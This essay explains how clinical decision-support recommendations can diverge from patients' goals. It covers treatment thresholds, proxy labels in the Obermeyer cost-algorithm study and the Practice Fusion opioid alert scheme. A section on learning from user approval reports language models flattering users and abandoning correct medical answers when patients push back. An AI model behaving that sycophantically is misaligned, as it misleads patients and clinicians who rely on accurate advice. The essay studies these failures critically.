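# How decision-support recommendations can diverge from a decision maker's objectives, and how designers detect it

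## What makes a recommendation right for the person deciding

A decision-support system is software that helps a person choose. In medicine, these systems include alerts and reminders, order sets, diagnostic support and summaries of patient data, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on which of them it regulates as medical devices. Some only present facts to a doctor. Others recommend an action, and a recommendation depends both on facts and on someone's judgment about which results are good and how good they are.

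Deciding whether to take antibiotics for a sore throat is a simple case. The cause may be a streptococcal infection, which antibiotics treat, or a virus, which they don't. Either way, they can cause side effects. *How do physicians decide to treat*, an empirical study of such choices, divides the doctor's task into two steps: judging how probable the infection is, then judging whether the benefit of antibiotics outweighs their harm. If software accurately estimates the probability at 30% and no further test is available, the patient still needs the second judgment to decide whether to take the antibiotics.

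The decision maker is the person whose choice the system supports: the patient, the clinician acting for the patient, or both. The vendor that sells the system, the hospital that installs it, and the insurer that pays for the care that follows also have a stake in its recommendations. The designer (whoever builds, configures or deploys the system) decides what data it learns from and what information it can use. The interests of these parties overlap only in part. Payment for professional services in the United States is still mostly fee-for-service, according to PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), so a hospital earns more when patients have more visits and procedures, while an insurer generally pays out less when they have fewer. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a report on a 2026 article in the journal NEJM AI, gives the example of a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A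 system shaped by a fee-for-service hospital recommends an MRI scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends that he wait and try physical therapy, and a doctor could defend either recommendation.

Such differences also arise from things other than money. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy who is short, though not extremely so, with no known medical cause. The boy may think even a possible gain of two centimetres is worth two years of daily growth-hormone injections. His endocrinologist may weigh the rare adverse effects and the likelihood of little or no gain, and the payer and the drug maker may each take a different view. All of them could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether he should have the injections.

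### Expected utility

The standard account of a good choice keeps those two things apart. Bundorf and Polyakova (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare*, put it in terms of what a person needs to know: how likely each possible result is under each option, and how much the person values each result. They call the first "prediction" and the second "preferences". To combine them, take one option, multiply the probability of each result by its value, and add up the products. The total is the option's expected utility:

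expected utility of option a = Σ P(y | a, x) × u(y)

Here y runs over the possible results, x is what is known about the patient, P(y | a, x) is the probability of result y if a patient like this takes option a, and u(y) is the value of that result to the decision maker. The function u is the objective, or utility function. The best option has the highest total.

According to *Rational decision making in medicine*, no theory of choice other than expected utility is known to meet every mathematical axiom of rationality. This is a strong argument for expected utility, but the axioms only require a person's choices to be consistent with one another. They leave open what the person should value, so a patient who would do anything to avoid surgery and a patient who would do anything to live longer can both satisfy them. People do not reliably choose this way in practice, but expected utility can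 still be a useful standard for judging a recommendation.

### The decision threshold

When the choice is simply whether to treat, the sum reduces to a single cut-off. The cut-off comes from a model by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who later extended it, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), to cases where the doctor can also order a test first. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the simpler version, in which no further test is on offer. There are four possible combinations, each with its own utility:

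| | Infection present | No infection |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | U1 | U2 |
| No antibiotics | U3 | U4 |

If p is the probability of infection, the two options have these expected utilities:

treat: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

do not treat: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Two differences carry all the information that matters. For a patient with the infection, B = U1 − U3 is what treatment gains, and so also what a missed case costs. For a patient without it, H = U4 − U2 is what needless treatment costs. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p × B − (1 − p) × H. Treatment is the better option when this is positive, which happens when

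p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues write it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H), which shows that it depends only on the ratio of B to H.

Two patients with sore throats each have a 30% probability of infection. Anna considers a missed infection nine times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics, so H is 1, B is 9 and her threshold is 1/10, or 10%. Treating her has an expected gain of 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.0, so she should take the antibiotics. Ben considers the two errors equally bad, so his threshold is 50%. Treating him has an expected gain of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4, so the same accurate prediction supports recommending against antibiotics for him.

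Published models use weights across this whole range. In *Friend or Foe*, which is mainly about an AI adviser that may be hostile, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) score a correct treatment at 1, a needless one at −1 and no treatment at 0, which gives Ben's threshold of one half. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) assume that missing a case of pneumonia on a chest X-ray is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1%.

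Few patients would state such a ratio unprompted, but clinicians can work it out indirectly. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. This is a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A man with school-age children might want a lower threshold, while a man who dreads invasive procedures might want a higher one.

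*Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings* compared a model for deciding on prostate biopsies with a fixed rule based on a blood marker. With a cut-off of 25%, the model avoided 44 biopsies and missed no more clinically significant cancers than the fixed rule. With a cut-off of 30%, it avoided 65 biopsies and missed 6 more cancers. Raising the cut-off therefore spared 21 more men a biopsy, of whom about 6 had a cancer that the biopsy would have found and about 15 would have had a needless biopsy. The lower cut-off is better for men who consider a missed cancer as bad as nine needless biopsies, because missing 6 cancers is then as bad as 54 needless biopsies, and the higher cut-off avoids only 15. If they consider a missed cancer only as bad as two needless biopsies, the 6 missed cancers are equivalent to 12, and the higher cut-off is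 better.

The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works, which is easy to overlook. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of the people who take it. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only for people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because at that risk it prevents heart attacks in 1% of people, the same share it harms. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also account for how the patient weighs the two events, so a patient who considers the side effect twice as bad as the heart attack has a threshold twice as high. A system can therefore predict heart attacks perfectly and still recommend the drug to the wrong people if its designer has misjudged the drug's effects.

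### Potential outcomes

Statisticians call the results a patient would have under each available option the patient's potential outcomes. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) traces the idea to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on agricultural field trials and credits Donald Rubin with popularising it in the 1970s. For a yes-or-no treatment such as the drug, Y¹ is the patient's outcome with treatment and Y⁰ is the same patient's outcome without it. The treatment effect for that patient is Y¹ − Y⁰.

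Once Anna has taken the antibiotics, her doctor can observe how she recovers with them but not how she would have recovered without them. Her recovery without them is a counterfactual outcome, the result of the option she did not choose. More records do not solve this problem, because doctors can observe only one of the two outcomes for each new patient too.

Identifying a treatment's average effect requires much weaker assumptions than identifying its effect on a particular individual. A quantity is identified if ideal data of the available kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Korf, Hunink and colleagues (2026) explain what this means for medical decision analysis in *Decision-analytical models as causal models*. In a perfect randomised trial, the average outcome in the treated group equals the average outcome if everyone had been treated, and the average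 outcome in the untreated group equals the average outcome if no one had been. This relies on three assumptions: the groups are comparable, every patient could have been assigned to either group, and each patient's outcome depends only on that patient's own, clearly defined treatment.

Suppose that 60% of treated patients in a trial recover and 40% of untreated patients do. The trial identifies the average effect, which is 20 percentage points. But the data would be the same whether the treatment helped 20% of patients and harmed nobody, or helped 60% and harmed the other 40%, who would have recovered without it.

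This ambiguity does not affect expected utility in its usual form. The formula scores each result separately, so it depends only on the probabilities of the results under each option, and a good enough trial provides those for the kinds of patient it enrolled. The ambiguity matters when the decision maker also cares whether the treatment made a patient worse off than no treatment would have.

Most medical data come from ordinary care, where doctors choose each patient's treatment. To learn about treatments from these records, an analyst has to assume that treatment was as good as random among patients who look alike in the data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that this assumption fails if doctors acted on something the records leave out, such as their own impression of the patient. Sometimes no test on the data can reveal this failure.

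### Divergence

A recommendation diverges from the decision maker's objective when another option would serve that objective better, given the information available. If the software applies a 50% threshold to everyone, its advice suits Ben but diverges from Anna's objective.

Whether a recommendation is right depends on whose objectives it is judged against. Autor and colleagues use a similar standard when they call a system aligned if it maximises the human's expected utility. In their X-ray example, though, the human is the engineer who builds the system, whose preferences may reflect those of the doctors, the hospital or the software company. A system could fully meet that definition on the hospital's behalf and still diverge from the patient's objectives.

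Whether a recommendation diverges from a person's objectives also depends on the option recommended, whatever the reason for it. The man with back pain may want the scan for his own peace of mind. If so, the hospital's system has given him the right advice for the wrong reason. A designer can therefore learn little from a single recommendation about the goal that produced it, and needs cases in which the patient's goal and the suspected rival goal call for different options.

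Prediction error is different from divergence, but it can cause it. If the true probability of Anna's infection is 30% and the software estimates 40%, the advice is still right because both figures are above her threshold. Similarly, if a patient with a 5% probability of infection is advised to skip antibiotics and turns out to be infected, the advice was still sound when the doctor gave it. An error causes divergence when the available information would have supported a better estimate and the mistake moves the estimate across the threshold. Common measures of accuracy can miss such errors. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a cancer model's predictions by ten. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so its score for distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients does not change, but a man with a 40% risk is told that his risk is 4% and declines a biopsy.

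A clinician can also cause harm by misreading correct advice or rejecting it for a bad reason, but that harm is not evidence of divergence. An override, in which the clinician departs from the system's recommendation, does not prove that the system was wrong. The clinician may have been mistaken, or may have had information about the patient that the software lacked.

Advice can also differ without anyone being mistaken. Anna and Ben should receive different advice, and two doctors may set different thresholds for the same patient because they have different ideas of what that patient wants. Treating every such difference as an error would push a designer towards one threshold for everybody, which would itself make some recommendations diverge from people's objectives.

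Clinicians can catch some of this if they can see how the software reached its recommendation. A doctor who sees a probability of 30% can apply Anna's threshold, but one who sees only "no antibiotics" cannot tell whose threshold the software used. US rules have recently become more accepting of software that gives a single recommendation. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one to avoid regulation as a medical device. The agency dropped that condition in January 2026, as the law firm Cooley reported in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The software must still let a health professional independently review the basis for its advice, which for a treatment decision includes the weights as well as the probability.

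To prevent divergence, a designer needs to know the objective, the outcomes under each option, and the preferences of the person deciding. The objective determines which results count, for whom, and over what period. Data seldom record it directly, so designers often train on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. To learn the outcomes, the designer needs either trials or records for which the assumptions about who received treatment are believable.

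Preferences are harder to obtain because the patient may not have settled them yet. Bundorf and Polyakova doubt that the usual shortcuts work in medicine. Recommending whatever satisfied similar people in the past assumes that those people chose well, and there is plenty of evidence that consumers often do not. Imitating an expert gives every patient recommendations based on the expert's preferences. Many patients work out what they want only while discussing the options with a clinician, so the weights the software needs may not exist until after it has made its recommendation.

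## Systems trained on a stand-in for the real goal

To train a predictive model, a designer picks one column of past data, called the label, and adjusts the model until its predictions match that column as closely as possible. Ideally the label would measure the real goal, such as how much each patient would gain from a treatment. Medical records don't contain that measurement, so the designer uses a proxy.

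A model can predict a proxy perfectly and still recommend the wrong person. Suppose a clinic has one place in a programme for its sickest patients and gives it to whoever a model expects to cost the most next year. Each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year for people who can easily see a doctor, but only $1,500 for people who can't. Carla has five illnesses and lives far from the clinic, so she will cost $7,500. David has four and lives next door, so he will cost $8,000. The model predicts both costs exactly, so the clinic gives the place to David, even though Carla is sicker.

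Ranking by a proxy is safe if the proxy rises with the goal in the same way for everyone. Cost doesn't, because it also depends on how easily a patient can reach a doctor. More data can make the ranking worse. A cruder model that used only the number of illnesses would predict costs less accurately but would rank Carla first.

### Choosing patients by predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents this problem in software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The programmes gave people with complex needs dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places were expensive, so hospitals wanted to offer them to the patients who would benefit most. Because benefit is hard to predict, they assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Need is also hard to measure, so developers used predicted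 cost as a stand-in for it. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer and colleagues had access, rare for outside researchers, to the software's inputs, scores and label, and could link them to patients' later medical records. Their sample included 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software predicted each patient's total medical spending for the next year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. It did not use race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For those above the 55th, the software prompted their doctor to consider it.

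Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the score did not accurately measure need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

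Cost understated illness because Black patients received less care for the same conditions. With the same number of chronic illnesses, their care cost $1,801 less per year than White patients' care. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Lack of insurance can't explain the gap, since everyone in the sample was insured. The researchers cite earlier work on several other causes, including transport, work and childcare, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and mistrust of the health system, but their own data do not show how much each contributes. Leaving race out of the inputs did not help, because the problem was the use of cost as the label.

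To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models the same way on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest in data kept out of training.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients as a share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
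| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the other columns changed by less than five percentage points. A designer who compared only the models' overall performance would have seen little reason to worry about which target to use.

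The study's best-known figure is larger. Removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. To calculate this, the researchers used a different method, replacing healthier White patients above the original software's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This required knowing how ill the patients actually were, so the figure shows the size of the disparity, not what a retrained model would achieve.

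Doctors' judgment did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvements into a future version.

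*Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (Star Tribune, 2019) identifies the software as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sold through its Optum division. New York regulators told the company either to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." That was true, but hospitals were using the model to find patients who needed help. The programmes did aim partly to reduce costs, though, and predicting cost was standard across the industry.

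Two of the same researchers later helped write *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that want to check their own software. It reports that predicting the wrong target was a far more common cause of bias than predicting the right target badly. This is based on work with dozens of organisations, though the guide doesn't give a count. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) returned to the cost example with a method for comparing labels on small samples. The method needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, so a designer could run such a check before building a full model.

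Regulation has moved more slowly. In July 2024 New York's financial regulator told insurers to test their AI systems for unfair discrimination (Newsday, *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*). The rule covers underwriting and pricing, but not the choice of patients for extra care.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the 2019 findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's replication largely resolves the concern about the single centre, but it tested the same product. The 2019 study also measured who was ill, not who gained from the programme. Choosing sicker patients is an improvement only if they benefit more, and changing the label from cost to illness does not test whether they do.

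### Learning from what clinicians recorded

Diagnoses are an imperfect measure of illness, though they look more direct than cost. A diagnosis is recorded only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor recognises the disease, and someone enters the code. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that these codes exist primarily for billing. A model trained on them therefore learns about access to care, clinical skill and payment as well as disease.

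*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows the effect with a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes, using a patient's age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index. Many people with diabetes have no diagnosis, so the model underestimated the true risk in every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A similar distortion can occur in a model's inputs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. All three are signs that a person uses a lot of health care, and none is relevant to stroke.

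Clinicians' judgments can also be wrong. Most US emergency departments use an index to decide whom to see first. It combines a nurse's rating of urgency with a forecast of the resources the patient will use. Resource use varies with race and insurance, so one hospital asked the *Playbook*'s team to check the index. A group of emergency doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss, and the team searched patient records for them. The index identified these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

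Software that learns to imitate treatment decisions has the same weakness. If doctors have often prescribed antibiotics for viral sore throats, a model trained on their prescriptions will recommend them too, and a test against past prescriptions will score those recommendations as correct. If a hospital earns money from scans and orders many of them, a model trained on its orders will recommend many scans, even if its designer never intended to increase the hospital's revenue.

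### Learning from users' approval

A company that runs a chatbot can't easily tell whether an answer helped someone, but it can record whether the person liked it. Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the score depends on users' approval, training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy.

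OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such failure. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in standard evaluations, and users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed, along with other changes made at the same time.

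In medicine, a model can go along with a user's false claim even when it has the knowledge to correct it. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write letters telling patients that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, and in earlier tests the models had matched brand names to generic names almost perfectly. Three GPT-4 models still wrote the letter for all 50 drugs in the test. When told they could refuse and reminded to recall the relevant facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and explained the mistake in 94% of cases.

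Newer models still give in. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases in which a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis without adding any new symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis 23.2% of the time. When the wrong diagnosis was a plausible alternative to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient named an invented disease, Sonnet 5 never accepted it and Luna accepted it in 2.8% of conversations.

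A simulated patient who expressed doubt without naming a disease changed the models' leading diagnosis more often than most of those who named one. Part of the problem is therefore that the models abandon an answer under any pressure, even when the patient has offered no diagnosis to agree with.

How often models abandon correct answers also depends heavily on the test. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), Ping, Çarık and colleagues found that five open-weight models gave up a correct answer in 7.0% of trials after a user challenged it with a false claim. The rate was 9.0% when the user claimed to be a physician and 5.1% for a layperson, so clinicians who use these models also need to be careful.

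None of these three experiments compared models trained on users' approval with models trained without it, so they can't show that such training caused the behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes earlier evidence that some forms of sycophancy grow stronger after training on human preferences. It adds that researchers often can't tell whether the reward signal, the training method or a combination of the two is responsible.

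A patient may also approve of an answer that works against their goals, even when every statement in it is true. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (2026) considers a patient who asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. A chatbot that gently works through the unlikely possibilities may give the patient the comfort they want, but it can reinforce the fear their treatment is meant to reduce.

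### Comparing alternative labels

A designer can look for a bad proxy by ranking the same patients on several plausible measures of the goal. If the rankings largely agree, the choice among those measures matters little. If they differ, the designer should look at the patients whom one measure selects and another leaves out, and ask which of them the system is supposed to help. In the 2019 study, such patients would include those with many chronic conditions and low costs.

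The *Playbook* describes a version for software that is already in use. The designer sorts patients into bands by their current score, then plots the average of another measure, such as the number of chronic conditions, for each group of patients within each band. If the score is a good guide to need, the groups' lines should lie close together. The designer then repeats this with other measures, such as blood pressure or blood sugar. Checking only whether the software predicts its own label would have missed the problem in the cost example, because the software predicted cost well.

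A designer can make the same comparison for a chatbot by ranking two versions by users' ratings and then by clinicians' judgments of whether the answers were correct. OpenAI had rough evidence of this kind before its April 2025 launch, when users' reactions favoured the new model but some expert testers had doubts.

The comparison shows where measures disagree, but someone still has to decide which is closer to the goal. It can also miss a flaw that all the measures share. A woman who never sees a doctor has no medical costs, diagnoses or blood-pressure readings, so all of these measures will rank her as healthy. The *Playbook* acknowledges that its own alternatives to cost have this problem. A survey that tests everyone in its sample, whether or not they seek care, would help reveal such people.

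The measures may also leave out the same part of the goal. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses "omitted payoffs", things people care about that the available labels capture only partly. If nobody recorded patients' pain or their travel time to appointments, comparing the existing labels will not show that either is missing.

Designers cannot avoid using a proxy, since no dataset contains a perfect measure of health, but some proxies are much better than others, as the retrained models showed. A designer who knows what distorts a proxy can also correct for it. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) does this for diabetes. Adding insurance status to a model trained on diagnoses made it worse at predicting who really had the disease. The corrected model instead treated diabetes as something the records did not show directly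 and allowed the chance of a diagnosis to depend on insurance. It predicted true diabetes better than the ordinary models did. However, building it required prior knowledge of how insurance affects diagnosis, and the correction depends on that knowledge being accurate.

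## Recommendations that serve a third party

The developers of the cost-prediction software chose a poor stand-in for a goal that most of their customers shared. A designer can also build a system to serve someone other than the patient or the doctor, usually because that party is paying. The best-documented example is a set of pain alerts that ran in US doctors' offices from July 2016 to spring 2019. Practice Fusion, the software company behind the alerts, admitted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) as part of a deferred prosecution agreement.

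### The Practice Fusion pain alert

Practice Fusion gave doctors its electronic medical-records software for free. It earned part of its revenue from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts that appeared while a doctor was seeing a patient. In autumn 2013 it began discussing such an alert with an opioid maker that the court papers call "Pharma Co. X". Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty in November 2020 to federal charges that covered these payments.

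The opioid maker sold highly addictive extended-release drugs. Its leading product was labeled only for pain that needed round-the-clock, long-term treatment and that other treatments could not adequately control. The two companies first considered a tool to help doctors judge whether a patient was suitable for long-term opioids, including whether the patient had a history of substance abuse. They instead developed an alert to increase sales.

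By March 2015 doctors had become more cautious about opioids, and the average dose of the maker's leading product was falling. Practice Fusion offered an alert based on the "brand objectives" of the maker's three extended-release products. These included reaching patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for the maker. Practice Fusion calculated that the maker would earn 5.8 to 7.8 times what it spent. In one version of the forecast, the alert would bring in 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue. The employee who built the forecast told colleagues to leave it out of the written proposal and explain it to the maker in person.

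The opioid maker was less optimistic, according to the formal criminal charge, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020). It allegedly expected 22,500 patients to switch to extended-release opioids and a return of 2 to 1, and later lowered the expected return to 1.31 to 1. These forecasts are among the allegations in the charge that Practice Fusion did not admit.

Under the contract, which took effect in March 2016, the maker agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past data, or $959,700 in total. Under its terms, the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage use of the maker's products. But in its notes from the first design call, Practice Fusion defined success as more prescriptions for the maker's drugs.

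The maker's marketing staff helped design the alert. In January 2016 its director of e-marketing asked for a checkbox for doctors to record that they had started an extended-release opioid, hoping it would prompt them to reconsider the patient's treatment. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved adding them as a treatment option.

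The finished program had three alerts. The first prompted the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient's life. It appeared if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third directed the doctor to make a follow-up plan. It appeared if the patient had scored 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

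The doctor filled in the plan from an alphabetical drop-down menu that included physical therapy, acetaminophen, biofeedback, surgery, referral to a pain specialist and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". Nothing in the menu indicated that extended-release opioids were riskier than the other options or that doctors should try something else first.

By the end of November 2016, the alerts had appeared during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 health professionals. A lawyer for the opioid maker attended a presentation of the results that December, expressed reservations and considered pausing the program. The program continued for more than two years, and the alerts appeared about 230 million times in all.

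Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Just over $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, including allegations that the company took kickbacks for thirteen other sponsored alerts and obtained certification for its software dishonestly. No court ruled on those other claims. The total covers much more than the pain alert, so it is not an estimate of the harm that alert did.

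The pain alert used fixed rules written by people rather than a model trained on data. This made it easier to inspect, because anyone with the rules could see which patients triggered each alert and what the menu offered them. A sponsor can influence a learned model just as well by choosing its label, its training examples or the measure of success, but no single line of code would show the change. The influence can also continue after the sponsor's involvement ends. According to the charge, doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions for extended-release opioids after an alert had appeared, and a model trained to imitate those prescriptions could learn to favour the same drugs.

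### Comparing the alert with guidelines

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain in March 2016, almost four months before the alerts went live. Staff working on the program at both companies read it. They took most of the treatments in the menu from a *New England Journal of Medicine* article on opioid abuse, and the maker's staff asked for opioids to be added. A reviewer could have compared the alert with these documents, the drug's label and the quality measure attached to the contract.

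| Source | Recommendation | The alert |
|---|---|---|
| CDC guideline | Prefer non-drug and non-opioid treatments for chronic pain | Listed opioids alongside them, with no order of preference |
| CDC guideline | Start with immediate-release opioids | Put both kinds on the same line of the menu |
| CDC guideline | Reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain, after at least a week of daily immediate-release opioids | Offered them to patients with less than severe pain and to patients who had never taken an opioid |
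| Journal article | Screen for substance-use disorder, and watch for other risks such as depression or a past overdose | Did not address any of the listed risks |
| Drug label | Use only if alternatives are inadequate, and only if the prescriber knows how to use potent opioids | Considered neither condition |
| Quality measure | Make a follow-up plan whenever an assessment finds pain | Asked for a plan only for chronic pain or repeated scores of 4 or more |

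Careless design would probably produce some errors that helped the sponsor and some that did not. Five of the six departures in the table made it easier for a doctor to choose an extended-release opioid. The last led to fewer treatment plans, so it did not obviously help the opioid maker. This pattern would give a reviewer good reason to ask whether anyone had paid for the design, but it would not prove that anyone had.

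Reviewers can make the same comparison without seeing the rules by entering invented patients. Suppose a woman who has never taken an opioid sprains her ankle in March and scores her pain at 5, then has a toothache in May and scores it at 4. Neither problem is chronic, but the two scores would trigger the third alert and its menu. The guideline would rule out extended-release opioids for her, while the sponsor would gain a customer if her doctor chose them. Her case can therefore help reviewers tell whether the software serves the patient's goal or the suspected rival goal. The case of a man with severe, continuous pain who already takes immediate-release opioids every day would be much less useful, since an extended-release opioid might be appropriate for him.

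The result depends on which guideline the reviewer uses. The government alleged that Practice Fusion let sponsors select the guidelines behind some of its alerts, so a reviewer should choose the guideline independently. Guidelines describe what is best for most patients, so a recommendation that departs from them may still suit a patient with unusual needs or preferences.

A line-by-line comparison can also miss advice that the software never gives. An alert about treating pain could follow the guideline in every line while the vendor offered no alert about addiction because nobody paid for one. Practice Fusion and the opioid maker discussed screening for substance abuse and then abandoned the idea. To find such gaps, a reviewer has to start with the guideline's recommendations and check which ones the software supports.

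The vendor's own records can provide evidence that a comparison cannot. At Practice Fusion, a change log that recorded who requested each edit would have shown that a marketing director had asked for the extended-release option. Records of how the vendor defined success can also help reveal a program's purpose. Practice Fusion's staff planned to measure switches from immediate-release to extended-release opioids, which would make little sense as a measure of success if the program's purpose was to relieve pain.

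### Measuring the alert's effect

The company also looked at pain, reporting in the December 2016 presentation that only 39.17% of patients on extended-release opioids had lower pain scores afterwards, the smallest share for any treatment it compared. Among patients with chronic pain, these drugs had the second-smallest share.

Doctors may have given extended-release opioids to the patients whose pain was hardest to treat, and those patients might have improved less on any drug, so this finding does not show that extended-release opioids worked worst. But the companies had no reason from this finding to think that more prescriptions would reduce pain, and the CDC had already found insufficient evidence that opioids relieved chronic pain in the long term. A company trying to relieve pain would have wanted to investigate. Practice Fusion also reported a general shift towards extended-release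 opioids since the launch, which was the change its sponsor had paid for.

Practice Fusion admitted that health professionals who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The criminal charge also alleges, based on this difference, that the alerts led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. The difference cannot establish this, though it may be true, because the alerts appeared for patients in pain. Suppose one doctor has 200 patients with persistent pain and another has 50, and both prescribe extended-release opioids to a tenth of them. The first doctor will see many more alerts and write 20 prescriptions, while the second writes 5, even if the alerts have no effect. The contract also called for messages about the program aimed at doctors who already prescribed immediate-release opioids, which could have widened the gap.

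To measure the effect properly, a vendor could switch the alert on for a random half of practices and compare prescribing across all their patients, which is fairly easy to do in software. If the alert is already running everywhere, the vendor could switch it off for a random half instead. Without randomisation, an analyst could compare how prescribing changed after the launch in practices with and without the alert, but would have to assume that prescribing would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups.

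According to the charge, the two companies later presented a public poster reporting that the share of care plans that included opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. But the alerts also caused doctors to write thousands more care plans each month, so the number of plans with opioids could have risen even as their share fell. For example, if the total had doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the number with opioids would have risen from 331 to 404. The poster did not report actual prescriptions for extended-release opioids.

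This uncertainty does not weaken the case that the alert's advice diverged from patients' objectives. Listing a dangerous drug as an option for the woman with the sprained ankle is bad advice even if her doctor ignores it. The kickback law did not require proof of extra prescriptions either, because it prohibits taking payment for recommending a product that a federal health programme may pay for.

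### The nH Predict litigation

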